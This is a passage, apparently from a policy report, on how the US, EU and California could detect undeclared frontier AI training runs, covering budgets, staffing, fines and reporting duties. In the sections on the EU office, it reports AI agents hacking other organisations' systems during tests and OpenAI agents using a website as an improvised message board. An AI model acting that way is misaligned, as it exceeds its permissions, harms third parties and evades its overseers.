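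Members of Congress know that the budget is small. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher budget but didn't want to endanger the bill.

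The unanimous vote suggests that Congress does not want the centre to fail. Members seemed more cautious about data centres, judging by a dispute over another bill at the same meeting. That bill would direct NIST to improve the measurement of data centres' energy and water use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw it if she offered an amendment on how this use affects nearby communities. Babin replied that he encouraged debate, but that nobody should assume the committee would automatically consider an amendment.

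The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute. The British government founded that institute in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and gave it no statutory power over developers either. Its larger budget gives British officials no right to see a model, but it probably helps them get invited, because a well-equipped institute can offer a developer a competent test that would be expensive to arrange elsewhere. The American centre, with a few dozen specialists at most, has less to offer, although most leading developers are in its own country.

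### Departures, and reports that stopped

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and other staff have left too. Turnover would weaken any agency, but it probably does more damage to one that depends on developers' goodwill, because each new director has to rebuild relationships with developers, while a regulator could make formal demands instead.

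In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The results may have become too sensitive to publish as models got better at hacking, the centre may have lost the people who wrote the reports, or someone may have wanted the centre to stay quiet. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. Scale still published results from its joint project with the centre in late October, so some of the centre's work was still being made public.

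OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely ask for a stronger examiner, but a competent federal tester could spare developers several different examinations by other bodies, and a tester without legal powers is less burdensome than a regulator that has them. OpenAI may also think that the government should understand these systems.

The centre's role has also become less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms as evaluators of their safety practices, although the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked what government testing was for if companies were also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. Monitoring the White House Accord of September 2026 would be an obvious job for the centre. In the accord,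 the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others unintentionally, but the administration hasn't said how it will monitor those promises.

### The request to report to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report, at least informally, to a White House office, which the news agency didn't name. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. Their account is plausible but hard to check, because an informal arrangement may not leave an order or an organisation chart.

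Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Others think that officials closer to the president might win the centre more influence and a bigger budget. That hope is reasonable for a body that has no permanent director and must wait for Congress to decide how many experts it may hire.

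The new Super Intelligence Force could matter here, though nobody has publicly confirmed that it is the office in question. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

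Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that by appointing Clayton and Michael, the government is treating model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens this criticism a little, since his commission enforces consumer law, and Kupor might be able to help the centre recruit. Toh's worry about secrecy is stronger, because a group tasked with keeping America in the lead has a reason to dislike published evidence that an American model is unsafe.

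The centre had stopped publishing by August, but in November the former officials described the request as recent. Unless the informal arrangement is older than that suggests, it can't explain why the centre stopped publishing, though it could keep it from starting again. Without published reports, outsiders can't compare what the centre found with what officials later say about a model.

A direct line to the White House might even help with detecting training runs. If the centre's staff suspected that a company had an undisclosed model, they could tell someone with the authority to have Commerce demand the records. But if that person preferred not to know, the suspicion would go no further, and nobody outside would learn of it.

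### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied how the industry exerts influence, using 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

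| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
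| Media capture: influence over press coverage | 7 |
| Information overload: sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Nine interviewees were concerned about information management, where companies keep information back, while only one raised information overload, the flood of technical material that Wagner described. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another interviewee described companies answering official questions slowly or incompletely, which is a risk for a testing centre that can't compel an answer.

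Some of the help that companies offer could either improve regulation or weaken it. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The reason could be that industry-funded specialists protect their sponsors, or that people who understand the technology write better rules. Outsiders would find it very difficult to tell which, and they would have the same difficulty with specialists at the centre who had come from industry or hoped to move there.

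Most interviewees didn't think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. A majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. None suggested that companies were trying at the time to capture policy by restructuring government institutions.

The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, and the sample was small and partly chosen for convenience. Showing people a list of channels may also have made them more likely to name those channels. More importantly, the interviews took place when the AI Safety Institute was only a few months old, so they can't show whether companies had anything to do with its later troubles.

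### What companies cite in public comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, directly measured one channel, the written comments that agencies receive from outside. American agencies normally invite comments before they make a rule, and often when they are only gathering information. The study covered 40 such consultations on AI at ten federal agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages. A language model then extracted the evidence each comment cited. In tests against comments the researchers had annotated by hand, about four-fifths of the extracted citations were correct.

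In a statistical model that held comment length constant, a typical business comment contained about four citations and a typical university comment nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence, since their comments would then have been full of it. However, trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so some of the industry's heavier documentation may reach officials through its associations.

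Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. One possible warning sign came from an exploratory analysis. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a subject for further study.

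They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. This is a fair reading, but counting citations is a better test of Wagner's concern, that companies flood agencies with papers, than of the concern that matters for training runs, that agencies depend on companies for facts nobody else has. A company that withholds information will also have few citations in its comments, and its most valuable knowledge, such as the size of its next run, isn't in any published source it could cite.

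The researchers also couldn't measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule. The data don't cover private meetings. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

### Whether the centre has been captured

Some scholars speak more readily of capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that large AI companies' control over regulation and the public narrative threatens the rule of law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also expects capture, but he concludes that lawmakers should usually rely on general law about harm, fraud and contracts. He argues, for much the same reasons as Stigler, that large technology companies will shape any rules written specially for them. His argument has some force against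 detailed technical rules, but general law offers little help with detection, since a court normally hears about a model only after someone has been hurt and sues.

Carpenter and Moss's stricter test requires more than a suspicion of either kind. Its first condition, a defensible view of the public interest, is fairly easy to meet, since one can argue that the public needs a competent government tester that publishes what it safely can. The House committee's unanimous vote suggests broad agreement on at least the need for a competent tester. The second condition, a shift towards the industry's interest, is partly met, because a centre with little money, no permanent director and no published reports is less likely to embarrass a developer. But OpenAI wanted the centre to have more support, so a weak centre can't simply be described as what the industry asked for.

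On present evidence, the case for capture fails on the remaining condition. Nobody has publicly shown that a company sought the director's dismissal, the end of publication or the new reporting arrangement, or did anything that plausibly caused them. Trump initially put two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy, though both had left those posts by November. Their appointment suggests that officials and the industry shared an outlook, which Wei and colleagues would say makes capture more likely, but it isn't evidence that companies arranged what happened to the centre.

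A simpler explanation is that elected superiors control the centre. The Associated Press calls it an independent division, but it belongs to an executive department, and its staff already answered to the president through the Commerce Secretary. Voters chose a president who had promised a light touch on AI, and it is ordinary for a president to direct his own officials, even when the result is bad. The two explanations can also overlap. If companies persuade the president and he then quiets the centre, the companies have captured policy without influencing anyone who works there. Showing this would require evidence of what companies asked the White House for, which is harder to obtain than an agency's correspondence with the firms it tests.

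Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research and policy work, and stricter ethics and transparency rules. Most of these measures would make officials less dependent on companies but would do little if the White House wanted to keep a finding quiet. A legal duty to publish unclassified results would be more useful in that case. Congress could add one to Obernolte's bill, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

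## The European AI Office

The European Union has given its AI Office most of the legal powers that the American testing centre lacks. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that provide these models, test the models, impose fines and require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the office can use nearly all of them only if it already knows about the model.

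### Notifying the Commission of a large run

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 American order. On the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, a run of that size needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days and draws 4 MW, or 0.4% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

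The duty to report falls on the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will". The second trigger can come much earlier. According to a passage in the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), developers plan large runs and allocate the computing in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will pass the threshold.

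A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over 100 days performs 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and passes the European threshold at the end of the second day. A developer that waited until then would still have to notify the Commission by day 16, and one that followed the second trigger would probably notify it before the run began. The American order of June 2026 instead sets its timing by counting back from a model's release.

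The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. In either case, the Commission starts from the provider's own calculation.

### Finding a model that nobody reported

Under the Act, the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk if it "becomes aware" of one that the provider hasn't reported. It may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. But Article 52 doesn't give the Commission a way to find out about unreported models.

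The panel would probably be good at spotting a released model that performs far better than its provider's account suggests, but its members have nothing to test before release. The criteria for designation have a similar weakness. A European Commission question-and-answer page lists the model's number of users, scalability, access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities. A secret model has no outside users, and only its developer can evaluate it.

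The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes several channels for alerting the office. Anyone can complain about certain AI systems, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report its provider. Neither channel helps much with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A third channel lets people who work with providers report violations confidentially. This is the best way for the office to learn about an undeclared training run, provided that someone who knows about it is willing to report it.

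The following table sets out the main steps and where the office's information comes from at each one.

| Step | What starts it | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the provider learns that it will | The provider |
| Designation (Article 52) | The Commission becomes aware of a model, or the panel sends an alert | Experts, employees, customers or the press |
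| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission writes to a provider it knows | The provider |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The provider's information is insufficient, or the panel sends an alert | The model, through access from the provider |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk | The earlier steps |
| Fines (Article 101) | The provider breaks the rules or refuses a request | The earlier steps |

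Designation is the only step that can begin without the provider. Even the routine paperwork comes from the companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list notifications, incident reports and safety reports among the documents providers submit through a secure platform.

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply to model providers, so the office can't use them to demand a utility's meter readings or a chip seller's invoices. The office regulates the European market, but much of the training happens outside the EU, where most of those records are also kept. The three largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States, where the Commission doesn't issue building permits or oversee electricity companies.

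A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access to a model, but tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico, applies the 3% maximum to refusals too. The higher figure appears to be right, since Article 101 lists refusals among the breaches that carry it. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might choose to pay a smaller fine rather than disclose it.

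### Whether the Act covers a model before release

On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover a company's undisclosed models. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also depends on placing something on the market or putting it into service.

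The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told the journalist Joana Soares that a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run and last until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares, 2026). In the same article, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

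The disagreement has reached the European Parliament, where four members, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this in The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. That is narrower than what the Commission told Soares, because a training run that goes to plan involves no loss of control.

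The broad reading is fairly persuasive for a model that a company plans to sell in Europe, because a duty to notify once the company knows that the model will pass the threshold would make little sense if nothing before release counted. It is much less persuasive for a model that the company never intends to sell there. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, doesn't seem to be a provider. OpenAI is a provider of the models it sells, but it could argue that an internal research model is a separate matter.

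A company could also leave the decision open. It might train a model, use it internally for six months and then launch it in Europe. On the Commission's reading, the notification would by then be more than six months late, and the office could fine the company. But the office would have learned of the training run only from the public launch.

### The first requests for information

The office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account for providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part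 in informal talks. Borak (2026) reports that the recipients included companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These are sensible questions about known models. She didn't mention any question about which large training runs a company had carried out or which models it was keeping to itself.

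The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how binding they were. Mondaq says a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Euractiv reports that model providers have a legal duty to answer requests, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine them for not responding. If that is right, a company could ignore the first request with few consequences other than annoying the regulator.

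Virkkunen also said that the requests didn't go to every provider, because the office already had a close dialogue with some. This fits the approach described in a European Commission FAQ, which calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. Christoph notes that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice can also expect more trust and fewer requests than other companies.

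The AI Office has good reasons to start with dialogue. Engineers may explain more in a meeting than lawyers would allow in a formal reply, and a small office can't send compulsory questions about everything. But dialogue is less useful for detection, because the company largely chooses what to bring up. The companies that cooperate best also face the fewest questions that they must answer truthfully or be fined.

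The office does make formal requests when dialogue isn't enough. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but officials found them insufficient. Regnier said the rules had already made companies hand over information, but he declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it concerned models that the office hadn't known about.

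Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outside researchers could use the list to check whether a well-known model was missing, but they would not notice the absence of a model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

### How the office learned about the incidents of 2026

The office's experience with incident reports gives a rough idea of how it would learn about an undeclared run. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both had told the Commission before the news became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Self-reporting worked in those cases, before the office could impose fines.

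It worked less well for an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. OpenAI filed no incident report with the office, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers disclosed the incident in September. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board.

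Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read the reporting duty narrowly, so this may not have been concealment. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without saying exactly how serious they must be, and OpenAI says that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks. It couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for vulnerabilities to exploit. A company could read the duty to give notice of a training run just as narrowly, by deciding that a model is for research and therefore outside the Act.

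An undeclared training run would also be harder for outsiders to find. RubyGems administrators and users can examine what happened on their own system, but a company that trains a model on its own chips leaves no evidence on anyone else's computers for security researchers to investigate.

### How many people the office has

In December 2024 the office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked specifically on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, called the office massively understaffed. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

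A Commission official put the office's staff at about 145 in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published in August 2026, but The New Indian Express reported around 125 that October. The sources may have counted temporary staff differently. If the lower figure is right, the office had grown very little in a year.

| Date | Total staff | Staff on the most relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
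| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No separate figure |
| July and August 2026 | About 145 | About 36 on the most advanced models; 71 including the compliance unit |
| October 2026 | About 125 | No separate figure |

Unit A3, which handles the most advanced models, matters most for detecting training runs. It has 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 according to tportal. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71.

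The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 more positions across the two units, which the Commission expects to become available during 2027. These may be the same posts. If so, most of the extra staff announced for the start of enforcement will arrive during its first or second year.

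Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer scarce specialists more. Its staff must also be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

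Recruitment takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The delays were longest for senior posts. Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and during that time it helped prepare the code of practice for the largest developers. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, is an experienced Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the verification of AI systems.

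The office has still hired some very capable people. Transformer lists a researcher from Oxford, a former Google employee and a specialist from the British institute among the safety unit's early recruits. A few people like these could check a developer's FLOP calculation. They would have less time to search for undisclosed training runs, because the unit must also assess risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

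### Whether a small office is enough

The best defence of a small office is that it has only a few companies to watch closely. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for active enforcement, advised regulators to concentrate on the small number of providers with the most capable models. Her advice was about priorities and did not argue for a small staff, but it does make the task look more manageable. If ten companies mattered, the unit's 36 people would allow three or four per company. There would be roughly one person for each of the 30 or so companies that received requests.

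The office can also appoint outside experts from the scientific panel to carry out evaluations. Because the Commission imposes the fines itself, it doesn't have to wait for 27 national authorities to act. Waiting for national authorities has slowed the enforcement of European data protection law.

Large fines could make up for a low chance of detection. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Suppose the office had only a 10% chance of discovering an undeclared run, and would then impose only a tenth of the maximum. The expected fine would be

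€9 billion × 0.1 × 0.1 = €90 million.

The staff time needed to file a notification costs far less than that. A company with Alphabet's revenue should therefore comply unless it expects notification to cause much more serious problems, such as delays, leaks or demands to change the model.

For a company with no products, three per cent of turnover is almost nothing, so the €15 million maximum applies. Under the same assumptions, the expected fine is €150,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. Fines are therefore the weakest deterrent for a well-funded laboratory that trains in private and sells nothing, and such a laboratory may not be a provider under the Act.

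Critics want the office to have many more staff. Voss asked for more than 200 people in the two main units by the end of 2025, but 71 worked there in August 2026. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks later asked for the same number in an open letter. It expects a team of 36 to enforce the law selectively, mostly in response to complaints.

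More staff would help the office read reports and test models, but whether they would help it find an undeclared training run depends on their tasks. Hiring a hundred officials who only assessed companies' documents would not make the office more likely to notice a missing one. Hiring even five might, if they tracked data centres and chip purchases, as Epoch AI does from public sources, and compared them with the notifications the office received.

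### Confronting American companies

Benifei wants the Commission to give the office political backing as well as staff, but there is some reason to doubt that it will. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

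The US government can also limit the office's access to models. After the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the EU waited months to test Mythos, and the same official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it will still need access to the models.

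This reluctance differs from the protection of a national champion. Most leading developers are American, so European politicians have less reason to shield them for the sake of domestic industry. But if the Commission ordered a company to withdraw its best model, European businesses that had built products on it would suffer, and the American government might retaliate. None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because fear of retaliation could explain the Commission's caution even if the companies did nothing to encourage it.

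The Commission's record suggests it is willing to investigate American companies but slow to punish them. It fined Google despite the likely reaction. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect. Christoph notes, however, that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission sent requests to AI companies within three weeks of gaining its new powers, which is quick for a large bureaucracy.

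An easy next step would be for the Commission to ask every large provider for a list of its training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, including those for unreleased models. A company that now doesn't volunteer a run would then have to disclose it, refuse to answer or give a false answer. The request would be much less provocative than a fine. But a provider could reply that the Act doesn't cover its unreleased models, and the Commission might then have to defend its broad reading of the law in court before it got an answer.

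## California's disclosure law and the incidents of 2026

California's frontier AI law avoids the European dispute about unreleased models because it covers a developer from the start of a large training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun a run intended to reach that size. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. But it doesn't require a developer to tell the state that a run has begun or finished, so officials can learn of one only from what the company publishes or files for other reasons.

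### Who counts as a frontier developer

The threshold applies to the total computation used in the original training run and in everything the developer does to the model afterwards. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company becomes a frontier developer even though neither stage passes the threshold alone. Counting both stages closes an obvious loophole but makes coverage harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how much computation each stage used.

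Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to how much computing a company can afford. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could spend billions of investors' dollars on chips and still fall below that threshold.

Such a company would still be a frontier developer under California's law if it trained a large enough model, though the European law does not seem to cover it. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the California law's protections for whistleblowers. But it would not have to publish anything about the model until it made the model available to outsiders.

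### What companies publish and what they file in confidence

The confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
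| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Cal OES |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |

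If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades human control.

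Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much computing power they used. The basic transparency report covers items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The summaries of internal use are the most promising source on undisclosed models, since a company must consider the models it uses itself whether or not it plans to sell them. But the duty is to summarise "any assessment". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI (2026), points out that reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment, without minimum standards for the assessment, reward companies for doing it badly or not at all. SB 53 partly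 counters this by making large developers publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess internal use, though they write the framework themselves.

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature or the federal government. That provision doesn't mention the summaries, and Cal OES must limit access to them to staff who need them. California could therefore hold the only government document about an undisclosed model and have no clear authority to show it to the federal testing centre.

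Supporters of the law see its modesty as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) also values the evidence that SB 53 could generate. This is a good argument for starting with reports rather than licences, but it depends on the reports containing something that the government doesn't already know.

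### Who would notice a developer that never declared itself

The state planned a very small staff for the law. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give Cal OES $618,000 a year and two positions for SB 53, out of 1,914 positions in the whole office, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for household pets during evacuations. California's Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both SB 53 requests open.

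The budget money was for setting up channels to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and two people may be enough to handle these for a handful of companies. The department's eight posts were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and their work would include reviewing reports and investigating violations. Neither description includes looking for developers that had filed nothing.

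One good hire can make a difference in an office this small. A contributor to the Carnegie guide has since joined Cal OES. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the guide's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people know this subject well and that the state competes for them with the companies it oversees, though the moves aren't evidence of misconduct.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Anyone can report a critical safety incident in confidence through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, but they would first have to know about the incident.

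Whistleblowers are more likely to know what a developer is doing. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. These provisions are useful against a company that hides an incident or ignores its own framework, but much less useful for finding a training run, because an employee who knew only that the company was training an enormous model would have no violation to report.

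The Legislature anticipated part of this problem. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, taking into account whether people outside a company can verify that it is covered. The present definition is hard for outsiders to check because companies often keep their training compute secret. An additional test based on the number of chips a company owns or rents would be easier to check against sellers' and cloud providers' records.

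A company that did get caught would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. With the odds assumed earlier for Europe, a 10% chance of discovery and a penalty at a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost is

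$1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = $10,000.

Several violations would cost a developer more, and a scandal would probably cost it far more than the penalty. But the Senate analysis and the National Law Review both describe the penalty as applying to large frontier developers, so a laboratory without much revenue might not face it.

### How the law became so narrow

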